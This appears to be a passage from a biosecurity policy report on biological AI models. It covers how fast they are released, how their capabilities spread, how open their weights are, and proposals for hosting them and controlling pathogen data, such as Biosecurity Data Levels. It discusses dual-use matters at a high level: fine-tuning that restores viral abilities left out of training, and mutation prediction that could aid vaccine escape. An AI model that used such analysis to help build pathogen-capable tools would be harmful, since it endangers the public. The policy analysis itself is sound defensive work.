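| Evo 2 (Arc Institute) | February 2025 | 3 | Read and composed much longer stretches of DNA | Code, weights and training data published |
| Boltz-2 (MIT and Recursion) | June 2025 | 4 | Also predicted how strongly a drug molecule binds | Open source |
| RFdiffusion3 (University of Washington) | December 2025 | 6 | Designed proteins atom by atom, about ten times faster than before | Open source |
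| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 4 | Combined biological reasoning with more than 50 scientific tools and data sources | Approved organisations only |
| ESMC and ESMFold2 (Biohub) | May 2026 | 1 | Designed proteins that bind to chosen targets | Open source |
| AlphaGenome 2 (Google DeepMind) | November 2026 | 6 | Predicted what a DNA change does in a particular type of cell | API for non-commercial research; private preview for companies |

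Some of these were large steps. *Generative AI for Biosciences* (Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes how ESM3's developers used the model to design a fluorescent protein very unlike any natural one, which glowed when they made it. Evo 2 could process sequences about eight times longer than Evo 1 could and was trained on about 30 times more data, according to Drug Discovery News. Training it took several months on more than 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

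Other models mostly made existing work easier. Teran reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that RFdiffusion3 combined abilities that had previously needed separate models. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4, OpenAI's general model at the time, on six of the eleven tasks in a biology test called LABBench2, but did no better on the other five. Boltz-1 was important mainly because it was open source. According to Teran, it came out six months after AlphaFold 3 and performed comparably.

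Progress looks slower within a single family of models. Arc Institute posted Evo 1 in February 2024 (*Sequence modeling and design from molecular to genome scale with Evo*, 2024) and Evo 2 twelve months later (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, 2025). No Evo 3 appears to have been released by the end of November 2026, 21 months after Evo 2. Arc Institute's anniversary article, *Evo 2* (2026), describes new experiments with the existing model and names no successor.

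ESM3's closest successors, ESMC and ESMFold2, came 23 months after it, although smaller versions of ESMC had been available since December 2024. *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) was announced 17 months after the original AlphaGenome, and Boltz-2 came seven months after its predecessor. So a developer typically takes between half a year and two years to replace a model. The four-month average is shorter partly because several groups are working at once.

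### What Epoch AI counted

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has made a much fuller count. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, commissioned it to build a database of biology-related models released since September 2024. The researchers searched three collections of scientific papers and found about 34,000 candidates. Language models screened the titles and abstracts, then the full text of the papers that remained, and extracted details such as each model's size and training data. This process identified 1,196 models. Researchers checked every detail by hand only for the 72 they classed as notable.

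Epoch AI gives no end date for the collection, but it counted citations on 2 February 2026, and the newest model it names is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month. If the database covers about 17 months, the rate is about 70 models a month, of which four are notable. If it covers 20 months, the rate is 60 models a month, of which slightly under four are notable.

Epoch AI's notable models include leading general-purpose language models such as GPT-5.2, which are not strictly biological models. Its published percentages imply that the database has about 22 of these, probably all in the notable group. Without them, about 50 notable biological models remain, or roughly three a month.

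Many of the 1,196 models are also closely related. Developers made 253 of them by fine-tuning an existing model, which in 58 cases was ESM-2, a protein model from 2022. Someone could add a dangerous ability by fine-tuning, but most such projects have ordinary aims, such as finding where two molecules bind.

Epoch AI calls a model notable if, for example, its paper has more than 100 citations or appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, or if a well-known group built the model. These criteria measure attention, which is a poor guide to hazard, and recent models have had little time to collect citations. The database also misses much of what drug companies build for their own use. Models that predict a pathogen's properties, such as how easily a virus spreads, are the most relevant category for biosecurity and one of the smaller ones. A monthly rate for that category alone would be more useful to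 treaty negotiators than the total.

Later releases show the same problem with counting. In October 2026, Hugging Face and two research institutions released Carbon X, an open-weight model that works with both DNA and ordinary language. Its developers warned that it is worse at finding specific positions in long sequences and may give false answers to vague questions, according to UA.News' *China unveils AI for protein design from text descriptions*. Carbon X still adds one to the monthly total, just as AlphaGenome 2 does. Toolome, an online directory of biological AI tools, included at least two benchmarks, which only test models, among its new releases for early November 2026.

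### How much better the new models are

The experts who spoke to Teran for the spring 2026 scan described the preceding months as continued refinement, with no fundamental shift. Expert views of the longer trend differed more. Of the 21 experts Teran consulted in late 2025 for the winter scan, some thought DNA models like Evo were revolutionary and others found them underwhelming.

How fast the models improve depends heavily on the task. In one test of predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, AlphaFold 3 succeeded in 47% of cases and Biohub's system, two years newer, in 50%, according to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*. Biohub's system needed only a single sequence, whereas AlphaFold 3 also uses a set of related sequences. AlphaGenome 2 improved much more on its predecessor. In Google DeepMind's own test on data from 28 types of immune cell, it found 30% of the DNA variants that cause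 a change in gene activity, up from 16% for the first version, as reported in AGI's *AlphaGenome 2, l'IA che studia gli effetti del Dna sulle cellule* (2026).

Viruses are a harder case, and the one that matters most here. The EVEREST benchmark measures how well models predict the effects of mutations in viruses. Narrow tools built for viruses generally do better on it than large foundation models such as Evo 2, which learn from many kinds of organism. A *Nature Communications* study of November 2025 found that outside virology, too, general DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene expression (how active a gene is) and at identifying the mutations that change it.

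These results are weaker evidence of safety than they look. EVEREST tested the foundation models without fine-tuning them on viral sequences, and Teran thinks that fine-tuned versions might do better. Evo 2's low score probably also reflects the viruses left out of its training data, and it does not show that a similar model trained on those viruses would fail.

Specialised tools already perform quite well on some viral problems. Aharony (2026), in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, describes a model trained only on sequences from before 2020. The model predicted 66% of the common mutations that later appeared in the part of the Covid-19 virus that attaches to human cells. Such a forecast would be useful to vaccine developers, but it might also be useful to someone who wanted a virus to escape a vaccine.

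If small, specialised tools work best for viruses, the first dangerous capability may not appear in a large, famous foundation model. A few researchers with the right data could build the model that has it, and that model might not meet any of Epoch AI's criteria for being notable. A hosting agreement limited to the largest models would not cover it.

### General models that do biological work

General-purpose language models have improved faster than specialised biological tools. They can operate those tools for a user, and they have recently begun to do some of the design themselves.

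Coding agents have made the first route much easier. A scientist can now describe a task in ordinary language and let an agent install a biological model, run it and fix errors, work that used to require someone who could program. The non-profit SecureBio tested an OpenAI model with the company's biological content filters switched off (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The model scored higher than any previously tested on three of four knowledge benchmarks. It also did very well on protein design projects and at reproducing biological AI tools from published work. The ability to reproduce tools could shorten the time a rival group needs to copy a restricted model, if the method is public.

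The second route is newer. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that models in the GPT-6 family could design new protein shapes and sequences by reasoning and writing code, without using a specialised generative model. An internal research model matched or outperformed specialised tools on many protein design tasks but remained clearly weak at predicting a protein's whole structure.

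The laboratory evidence is more modest. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five medical targets. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then proposed the amino acid sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidates, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Just over half of those 35 bound to the same target. In a test of new sequences for three previously unseen shapes, 14 of 107 proteins bound.

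Biohub (2026) reported success rates of 36% to 88% for small binding proteins designed with ESMFold2. The two sets of experiments shared only one target, and a developer can raise its success rate by discarding more designs before testing, so the results are only roughly comparable. Even so, they give little reason to think that general models have overtaken the best specialised ones in the laboratory.

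OpenAI's results on computer tests were stronger. On a benchmark in which a model must build a protein around a given feature, 43.7% of its newest internal model's designs met the criteria, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion, apparently the original version rather than the 2025 one. But in an earlier account of its work with Retro Biosciences, OpenAI called computer-only tests of protein models "often of limited value", because a higher score may not mean the model is more useful. All of the GPT-6 figures come from OpenAI, and the preprint has not been peer reviewed.

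If these models continue to improve, a treaty that covered only models trained mainly on biological data would leave out some systems that can design proteins. That is another reason to define hazardous models by what they can do, but the host would then have to keep up with more frequent releases. Teran notes that OpenAI was releasing a new GPT-5-family model about every six weeks in spring 2026.

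General models are also getting better at biology overall. SecureBio combines their scores on several tests, including laboratory troubleshooting and writing code for laboratory machines, into a Bio Capabilities Index. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that the index has risen clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones because they refuse dangerous questions, so the index reflects both what a model can do and what its developer allows.

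### Limits set by data and laboratory work

More computing power would probably speed up progress in biological models less than it has for chatbots. Epoch AI thinks data limit biological models more than computing power does, and found that their largest training runs used about a hundredth of the computing power of those for leading general models. Larger biological models also do not consistently beat smaller ones, according to Aharony. But OpenAI found that GPT-4b micro, a small model for protein work, improved predictably with size and data. OpenAI measured this improvement with computer tests, a kind of evidence it distrusts.

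Biological data are plentiful for common proteins and well-studied organisms but scarce for unusual ones. Laboratories also use different measurement methods and often record too little about them, so a model trained on pooled data can learn false patterns. Teran points out that the gaps are worst for rare biological phenomena, which matter for both discovery and misuse. A model that would help someone alter a dangerous virus needs measurements of how altered versions behave, and few laboratories can make those measurements safely.

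At least one of Teran's interviewees disputed that data are the main obstacle, saying that "we have all the data points we need" and that only a cleverer system is missing. If so, a better algorithm could bring a sudden advance with no new experiments to give warning of it. The performance of specialised viral tools is some evidence against this view, because they seem to benefit from being closely fitted to viruses in a way that general models have not yet matched.

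Laboratory work is the other limit. Pinal, a Chinese model that turns written descriptions into protein sequences, produced 50,000 candidates for a fluorescent protein. Its developers chose 29 to make, and one glowed. The bacteriophage project had a higher success rate, with 16 working viruses among 285 designs tested, but the target virus has just 11 genes, and the team first had to fine-tune Evo 2 on thousands of similar genomes.

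A success rate of one in 18 is manageable when the virus is harmless to people and grows quickly in bacteria. It would be a serious obstacle for a human pathogen, because each test would need a secure laboratory and people willing to take the risk, and growth in a dish would not show how the virus behaved in a person. Better models would reduce the number of tests needed. If the rate rose to one in two, a small team might need only a handful.

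Robots may reduce the labour too. In a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in a closed loop. But experts told Teran that automated laboratories mostly repeat particular procedures and cannot yet switch between tasks as a human researcher does.

### Trials with novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with hands-on laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, which Aharony attributes to the research organisations Active Site and METR. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together resembled producing a virus in a laboratory. One group could use language models and the other only the internet.

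Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, though even that could have been chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

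The trial found no clear benefit, but it was too small to rule out a useful one. When only nine people finish, even a doubling of the success rate would be hard to detect. An effect at the upper end of the estimated range would matter a great deal if many people tried, while one at the lower end would mean that AI made people less likely to succeed.

No published randomised laboratory trial appears to have tested models from 2026, so the trial evidence is also out of date. In April of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each judged that their own newest models could give meaningful help to people with some technical background, but not the expert-level help needed for novel catastrophic weapons. Neither company based its assessment on a comparable laboratory trial.

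The trial also tested chatbots, whereas an international host would mainly hold specialised design models, which are more useful to trained virologists. A trial with virologists could test whether those using a restricted model got a harmless test virus to work in fewer attempts than colleagues without it. Recruiting for such trials would be harder, and researchers might reasonably publish only part of the results.

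### Which pace matters for hosting

The deadline for hosting depends on when a model will first help a skilled person make a dangerous pathogen. The number of models released is a very poor guide to that date, because seventy models released in a month could all be harmless, and the first to give such help could be a specialised tool from an obscure laboratory.

The most useful measure would be each important new model's performance on a fixed set of hazardous tasks, with results checked in the laboratory using harmless stand-ins such as bacteriophages. Testers would need to fine-tune the models first, because users can do the same. SecureBio's index does part of this for general models. Aharony finds much less published work on biological models, and notes that a catalogue can record a model's size and openness without showing what people can do with it. Governments therefore cannot currently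 estimate the deadline from public data, and little evidence supports a confident claim that it is two years away, or ten.

The counts are more useful for planning the host's work. Someone would have to decide which new models to host, and a small technical team could handle three notable biological models a month. Seventy is too many to test in a laboratory, but the team could quickly screen them by their training data and intended purpose.

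Even if biological AI improves steadily on average, the dangerous ability could arrive suddenly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought a sudden advance in finding software flaws, and Teran thinks a comparable jump in biological reasoning is possible. For specialised models, new data may give some warning. If a laboratory published thousands of measurements of how mutations change a dangerous virus, other groups could train a model on them within months. A technical team that tracked new datasets as well as new models might therefore notice the danger before anyone had built the model.

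## How fast the capabilities spread

Other researchers took about six months to release a free model that roughly matched AlphaFold 3, while Google DeepMind still decides who may download the original's weights. An international host could probably guard one model's weights as well as Google DeepMind has, but stopping other groups from building an equivalent would be much harder.

### AlphaFold 3 and its copies

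AlphaFold 3 is a leading biological model that began under restrictions. In May 2024 Google opened AlphaFold Server, a free website where scientists could run the model for non-commercial research. The company had first consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry, according to its *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). It also had a commercial reason to restrict access, because its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using the model to design drugs. DeepMind said that a web server struck the right balance between helping researchers and protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news story reposted by Human Progress as *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

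At first, users of the server could make only ten requests a day, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*, and could test proteins only against a fixed list of small molecules, so they could not enter a new drug candidate. Scientists objected that *Nature* had published the research without the code or weights, which made the results hard to check. DeepMind promised to release an open version within six months and did so in November.

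| Date | What became available | To whom | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AlphaFold Server | Anyone, for non-commercial research | 0 |
| 11 November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 code | Anyone, for non-commercial use | 6 |
| 11 November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 weights | Academic researchers, on request | 6 |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1, an independent equivalent | Anyone, as open source | 6 |
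| By June 2026 | AlphaFold 3 code under the Apache 2.0 licence | Anyone, including companies | 25 |
| November 2026 | AlphaFold 3 weights | Still only on request from Google DeepMind | 30 |

Google attached strict conditions to the weights. Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, requires applicants to name a non-commercial organisation and link to its website. Google approves requests at its sole discretion and aims to reply within three working days. Recipients may not share the weights outside their organisation, use them for commercial work, or train a similar model on the predictions. Each file carries an identifier unique to the request, so Google could probably trace a leaked copy to the applicant, though it could not get the copy back.

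The repository page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, shows that those conditions still applied two years later, even though Google had relaxed the licence for the code. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a November study of whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same answers on different kinds of chip, includes its inputs, code and predictions but not the weights, which readers must request from Google DeepMind.

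The length of the diffusion window depends on whether we measure access to Google's own weights or the ability to predict these structures. For the weights, the window was still open in November 2026, after 30 months. The academic release in November 2024 had not closed it, because Google still chose who received them. For the ability to predict the structures, the window lasted six months at most, because from November 2024 anyone could use Boltz-1 without asking permission.

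Teran judged Boltz-1's performance comparable to AlphaFold 3's, but similar average performance can hide weaknesses on particular tasks. The risk from a copy of a hazardous model would depend on whether it could do the one dangerous task, so a copy that was worse at everything else might still be good enough to cause harm.

The time between a model's announcement and the open availability of its capabilities has varied a great deal. It was zero for Evo 2, because the Arc Institute published the weights when it announced the model. OpenAI still restricted GPT-Rosalind to approved organisations seven months after releasing it, though outsiders cannot easily tell whether an open model already matches it.

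### Why copying took only six months

Google did not openly release AlphaFold 3's weights, but it published most of what another group needed to rebuild the model. The paper came with a detailed description of the method, and the Protein Data Bank, the main public collection of experimentally determined protein structures, is free for anyone to use, including companies. Google banned training rival models on AlphaFold 3's predictions, but this made little difference because rivals could train on the experimental structures instead. Boltz-1, an open model based on the published method, needed much less computing power to train than AlphaFold 3.

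Many people also wanted a copy, since academic researchers disliked the server's limits and drug companies could not use the official model at all. Boltz-1 was one of several efforts to make one. *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025) cites another, Protenix, which its developers call a "comprehensive" reproduction. The OpenFold consortium was testing its own version with collaborators by September 2025, according to the notice in Hugging Face's *OpenFold3*, and had released preview models by the following spring.

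DeepMind has since broken up its AlphaFold team. John Moult, a computational biologist, told *Scientific American* he doubted that this would do serious harm "because other people are now doing it, too" (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here's why scientists aren't alarmed*, 2026).

A hazardous model might spread more slowly than AlphaFold 3 did. Its developer could leave key details out of the paper, and the training data might come from experiments that few laboratories can do safely. A rival would then have to repeat the experiments before training a model, which could take years. Fewer groups would also want a model of dangerous viral mutations than wanted AlphaFold 3. But the coding agents that SecureBio tested can already reproduce biological tools from published work, and coding agents offered much weaker help in 2024. Six months is therefore a reasonable guide for a model built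 from a published method and public data, but not for one built on private measurements.

### How open most biological models are

AlphaFold 3 has formal access rules, but few of the 1,196 models in the Epoch AI database do. The table gives the published percentages. Where Epoch AI gives only a percentage, the numbers of models are calculated from it.

| Feature | Share of models | Number |
|---|---|---|
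| Public code for running the model | 58% | about 690 |
| Public training data | 46% | about 550 |
| Public training code | 28% | about 335 |
| Open weights | 23% | about 275 |
| Fine-tuned from an earlier model | 21% | 253 |
| Access only through an API | 3.8% | about 45 |
| Any documented safeguard | 3.2% | about 38 |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% | about 30 |

A model can appear in several rows. Fewer than a quarter of the models have open weights, but the others are not necessarily under anyone's control. Some researchers probably never got round to uploading the weights. If they published the training code and data, somebody else could train an equivalent, often cheaply. Most of these models are small by current standards, and the smallest training runs in the database took about a day on a single graphics processor.

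More than half of the models with safeguards are leading general-purpose language models. Epoch AI's percentages imply that only about 17 specialised biological models have any safeguard. About six of those filter their training data, and only one checks requests or answers while running. A university that publishes a model's weights cannot check requests as a company can through its API.

Many of the fine-tuned models start from ESM-2, which dates from 2022. Developers have also built 15 on ProtBERT and seven each on AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2. A downloadable model can therefore remain useful long after newer ones outperform it. Even if a host took custody of the most advanced protein models, researchers could keep adapting ESM-2.

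International collaborations also spread methods across borders before any model is released. Among the 865 models for which Epoch AI could identify the organisations, 249 (29%) came from collaborations between organisations in different countries. The true share is probably higher, because Epoch AI recorded only where each organisation has its headquarters. A government would often be unable to keep a new method at home because a foreign co-author would already know it.

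### What these shares do not show

None of the percentages measures how much hazardous capability is in circulation. Most of the models have ordinary uses, and it does not matter whether a harmless enzyme model has safeguards. A more relevant figure would be the share of models predicting pathogens' properties that have open weights, but the published results do not include it. If most harmless models were open and every dangerous one were closed, the overall figure would look needlessly alarming. It could also look reassuring while a model with a serious capability was open, because one model hardly changes the total.

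The safeguard figure is also limited because Epoch AI recorded whether a safeguard existed but did not test whether it worked. Researchers checked by hand every model that appeared to have a safeguard, so false positives should be rare. They did not check all the others, and a language model reading the papers could have missed safeguards that were mentioned only briefly or described elsewhere. The true share may be a little above 3.2%, but it would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion that few models have safeguards.

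Most of the drug companies' private models are missing too, and Epoch AI left out about 165 papers that it would have had to buy. The field is therefore more closed than the database suggests. Universities produced most of the models in the database, but companies produced a much larger share of the notable ones. The most capable models may therefore be less open than average, which would leave more models for a host to take into custody.

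### How far open general-purpose models trail closed ones

General-purpose models matter here because some can now operate biological tools or design proteins themselves. The best open models still tend to be behind the best closed ones. In August 2026, The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* described Chinese open models as typically lagging behind the most advanced American software, but did not estimate by how many months. It also reported that the Chinese start-up Moonshot had shaken investors' confidence in the American lead by releasing its Kimi K3 model in July. Teran wrote that spring that the gap between the leading national AI programmes had narrowed.

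The lag between closed and open models depends on the test. One way to measure it is to count the time from when a closed model first reaches a given score to when an open model matches it. That may be a few months for writing code and much longer for a skill that few developers train for. Someone planning international hosting would want the lag on a fixed set of biological tasks, measured with safety refusals removed, since anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove them.

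Specialised biological models are often open from the start. RFdiffusion3, Boltz-2 and Evo 2 were all free to download on release, so there was no closed predecessor for an open model to catch up with. A university can also afford to copy most biological models, but not a leading chatbot. For both reasons, capabilities should spread faster in specialised biology than in general AI.

Biological capabilities could spread more slowly than general-purpose ones because of private data. General-purpose models learn largely from text that several companies can obtain, whereas a biological model may depend on measurements that one laboratory made and never published. Competition is also weaker for specialised tools. Chinese companies release open chatbots partly to win customers from American rivals, but a tool for predicting how a rare virus mutates would attract few customers. The lag for general-purpose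 models is only a rough guide to how long a hazardous biological model would stay rare.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Some developers have tried to keep the most worrying abilities out of the models they release. Epoch AI gives two examples, Evo 2 and the downloadable version of ESM3, whose developers removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data.

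The exclusion seems to have weakened Evo 2's predictions about human viruses, as its developers intended. Its low EVEREST score does not show by how much, because large general models tend to do worse than specialised viral tools on that benchmark anyway. A clean measurement would compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the viral sequences and one without. A trusted host could reasonably build the version that the developers decided not to build, and keep it secure.

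According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, a capability that developers withhold may be partly recoverable from an open model. Excluding data from training may still be worthwhile, because it raises the skill and effort needed and adds little burden for the developer. But it makes the model less useful to people working on vaccines. The developer also cannot strengthen the protection once the weights are public, whereas with an API it can tighten the rules the day after finding a problem. Data exclusion is therefore a reasonable precaution for models of moderate risk, but the most hazardous would still need custody.

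### The move towards closed models

Some of the strongest biological models are becoming harder to copy. Isomorphic Labs, whose drug-design work was one reason for the early limits on AlphaFold 3, has announced a successor called the Drug Design Engine. Teran reports that the company attributes the system's large gains to unpublished data and methods. The developers of Boltz, whose open model ended AlphaFold 3's exclusivity, have agreed to train models on the drug company Pfizer's private data. Boltz-1 was possible because the data it needed was public, but a rival trying to copy either of these newer efforts would not have that advantage.

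Isomorphic and Nabla, which both design drugs with AI, give outsiders no access to their latest models. OpenAI is less strict with GPT-Rosalind, whose early approved users included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Teran thinks the Chinese company Alibaba may also be moving from open to closed releases in search of profit. Even publicly funded work may become less open, because a November 2025 White House order on AI for science requires strict data controls for collaborators outside the federal government.

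Some tools are still open. Scientists widely use Boltz-2, and the OpenFold consortium released all of its training data, though Teran considers this release an exception to the general trend. The field may be splitting, with companies keeping tools that depend on expensive private data to themselves while universities still publish the rest.

This should lengthen the diffusion window for companies' models, but perhaps not for the models that matter most to biosecurity. Companies keep models secret because they are valuable, and the most valuable ones mostly design medicines. A model that predicts how a virus might escape immunity could have little commercial value and still be dangerous. An academic group might publish it for good reasons, such as helping vaccine developers, and no company would have a financial interest in stopping the group.

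Closed models can also be easy to use. Teran notes that a growing number of companies sell biological design through websites or APIs, so customers can use the capability without having the model's weights. The safety of this depends on whether the company checks its customers and monitors what they do. If it does neither, the capability is already available to anyone who can pay, although the company could still withdraw the service. An international host could also cut off access, which nobody can do once a model has been downloaded.

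Even careful restrictions on access can fail. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to vetted cybersecurity partners, and reports of unauthorised access appeared within days. Unauthorised use is less serious than theft of the model's weights, because the developer can close the account, but the episode suggests that a host should expect attempts to gain access as soon as it announces what it holds.

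### The American review of new models

A government could also slow the spread of hazardous models by examining them before release. The United States has a voluntary scheme for this, but it apparently leaves out open models. In August 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's new framework covers only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks, and that it contains an explicit statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The Straits Times also reported the exemption, focusing particularly on Chinese models.

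Both reports relied on unnamed people, and the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The public legal text behind it is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order does not mention biology or open weights, so the open-weights exemption must come from the unpublished framework. The order directs officials to set a classified threshold based on a model's cyber capabilities, and it states that nothing in that part authorises a compulsory licence for publishing a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) pointed out in October that the order does not publicly define "covered frontier model".

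The exemption for open models may not last. Officials told AI companies that they were considering whether to add these models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. That change alone would achieve little for biology, because a university's model of viral mutations would probably score zero on a test of hacking ability and so fall below a cyber threshold. The government would need a separate biological threshold, and smaller developers would need a reason to volunteer.

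The plan for handling models under review is more relevant to hosting. According to Axios, the models would stay in high-security environments for the 30 days, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employee access. That is close to what an international host would do, though for a short period and under one government. It was unclear whether the "trusted partners" given early access could include any foreign government.

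Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, defended the voluntary approach by saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after going through its process. His argument is an extreme version of the pacing problem, and is more convincing for detailed technical standards than for decisions about release. A rule that made developers wait for a biological safety test before publishing weights could still catch some dangerous models even if the test were outdated.

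## What a host could still control after models have spread

People have already downloaded Evo 2, RFdiffusion3 and many other biological models, and no agreement could recall those copies. A late agreement could still be useful, because someone who wanted to adapt a downloaded model to a dangerous virus would probably also need measurements of how different versions of the virus behave, which few laboratories can make safely, and then somewhere to build and test the designs.

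### New data on dangerous viruses

The most detailed plan for controlling such measurements appears in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026). It sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from the data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presented the scheme in *Science* the same month.

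| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Condition of access | Main controls added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access | Logs of who used what, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
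| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited identity | Physical security keys, hidden watermarks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and medicines | Approval of the particular use | Trusted research environment, decoy records |
| BDL-4 | Which variants of potential pandemic viruses are worse than the known natural ones | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, a record of where all data came from |

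Data about the same virus can fall into several levels. Its genome alone would be BDL-1 data. If a laboratory added results on how well different versions spread between people, the dataset would move up to BDL-3. It would reach BDL-4 if the virus belonged to a family that could cause a human pandemic and the results showed which versions spread better than the natural one.

At the top two levels, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment. Staff would check each result before it left, and nobody could export the weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data. The other rules would achieve little without this export ban, because a biological AI tool is, as one of Carter and Butchello's interviewees put it, a condensed form of its training data. Some of the controls still need work, because watermarks may not survive editing of the data and the secure environments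 health researchers now use were not built for large AI training runs.

The case for controlling data is that good biological data take money and expertise to produce, while computing power and code are easy to get. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the National Academies expect biological AI to keep needing large datasets. In *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology*, Aveggio, Carter and colleagues (2026) think the scarcity of well-curated datasets may be limiting the chance that an AI tool could produce a catastrophic pathogen, and they expect the risk to grow as better data become available. The scarcity may not last, because laboratories are getting quicker at measuring many variants at once.

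One objection is that much viral data is already public. Some of the BDL researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the human-virus sequences that its developers had left out. The model got better at predicting human-virus sequences it had not seen and which variants of the Covid-19 virus would escape immunity. So the missing data did limit the model, but anyone with the open weights and public sequences could presumably remove part of that limit.

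Bloomfield and colleagues answer this by applying their rules only to newly created data. They also think that sequences are the less dangerous part. Cells and whole organisms are so complicated that scientists can seldom tell from a genome alone how easily a virus spreads, so a model would need laboratory results linked to the sequences. The team acknowledges that this is an assumption. Several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses replicate and survive, and the levels would need revising if that approach kept improving. Researchers could test the assumption by training the same model with and without the laboratory results, and it would make sense to do so before many governments wrote the levels into law.

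They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to run the scheme in the United States. The board would write rules specific enough to leave little to local judgement, for example by naming virus families and quantities of data. Scientists would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. If Congress were slow, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, could start with its own grant holders.

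All this is national law, and Bloomfield and colleagues say it will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. But the United States could achieve a good deal alone. American laboratories generate most of the data at the higher levels, according to the notes to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast interview with two of the proposal's authors. An international host would add a secure place where foreign scientists could use such data. It would also add common grading, so that a dataset restricted in one country did not appear on a public website in another.

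BDL-1 might be the hardest level to agree on internationally, because it would end anonymous downloads of new animal-virus sequences, and negotiators in the PABS talks still disagree about anonymity. A host could begin with the top two levels, which affect far fewer people, and leave BDL-1 until later.

### Private datasets

Companies and laboratories already keep many valuable datasets to themselves. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, describes American biological data as highly siloed and considers this a weakness because researchers cannot easily combine datasets. For biosecurity, however, the siloing is partly an advantage because few copies of the data exist.

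A host would add little security to data that a drug company guards for commercial reasons. A host could help when the data's owner is small, or when the company closes or sells its assets. Carter and Butchello describe a small foundation that shares datasets for training biological AI. Its staff remove sequences matching known pathogens or toxins by hand, and give access to people who ask by email, most of whom they already know. The foundation has spent considerable time and money on legal work for licences, and worries about its liability. A host could take over most of that work.

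Trump and colleagues warn that company-owned and state-controlled data make it hard to judge what a model might become able to do. A host could let independent testers fine-tune a model on such data inside a secure environment and report only the result. Few companies would agree to this without strong legal protection, and governments with military datasets probably never would.

### Models that nobody has trained yet

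No copies of a future model exist yet, so its developer can still choose how to release it. Carter and Butchello published a managed access framework in January 2026 to guide that choice, basing it on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop. The framework has four risk levels, and at levels 2 to 4 it sets stricter conditions for downloading a model than for using it through an API.

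| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Scores whether two molecules will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Covers many organisms, but has no laboratory validation | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene-therapy viruses that escape existing immunity | The same users, if they also have a reason to need it | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
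| 4, high | Learned from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory results to validate it | The same users, if they also have a specific project that requires it | Identified users with a reason to need it |

To choose a level, a developer first uses a list of scenarios for eight types of tool to consider how someone might misuse theirs. Three things can then raise the level: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms.

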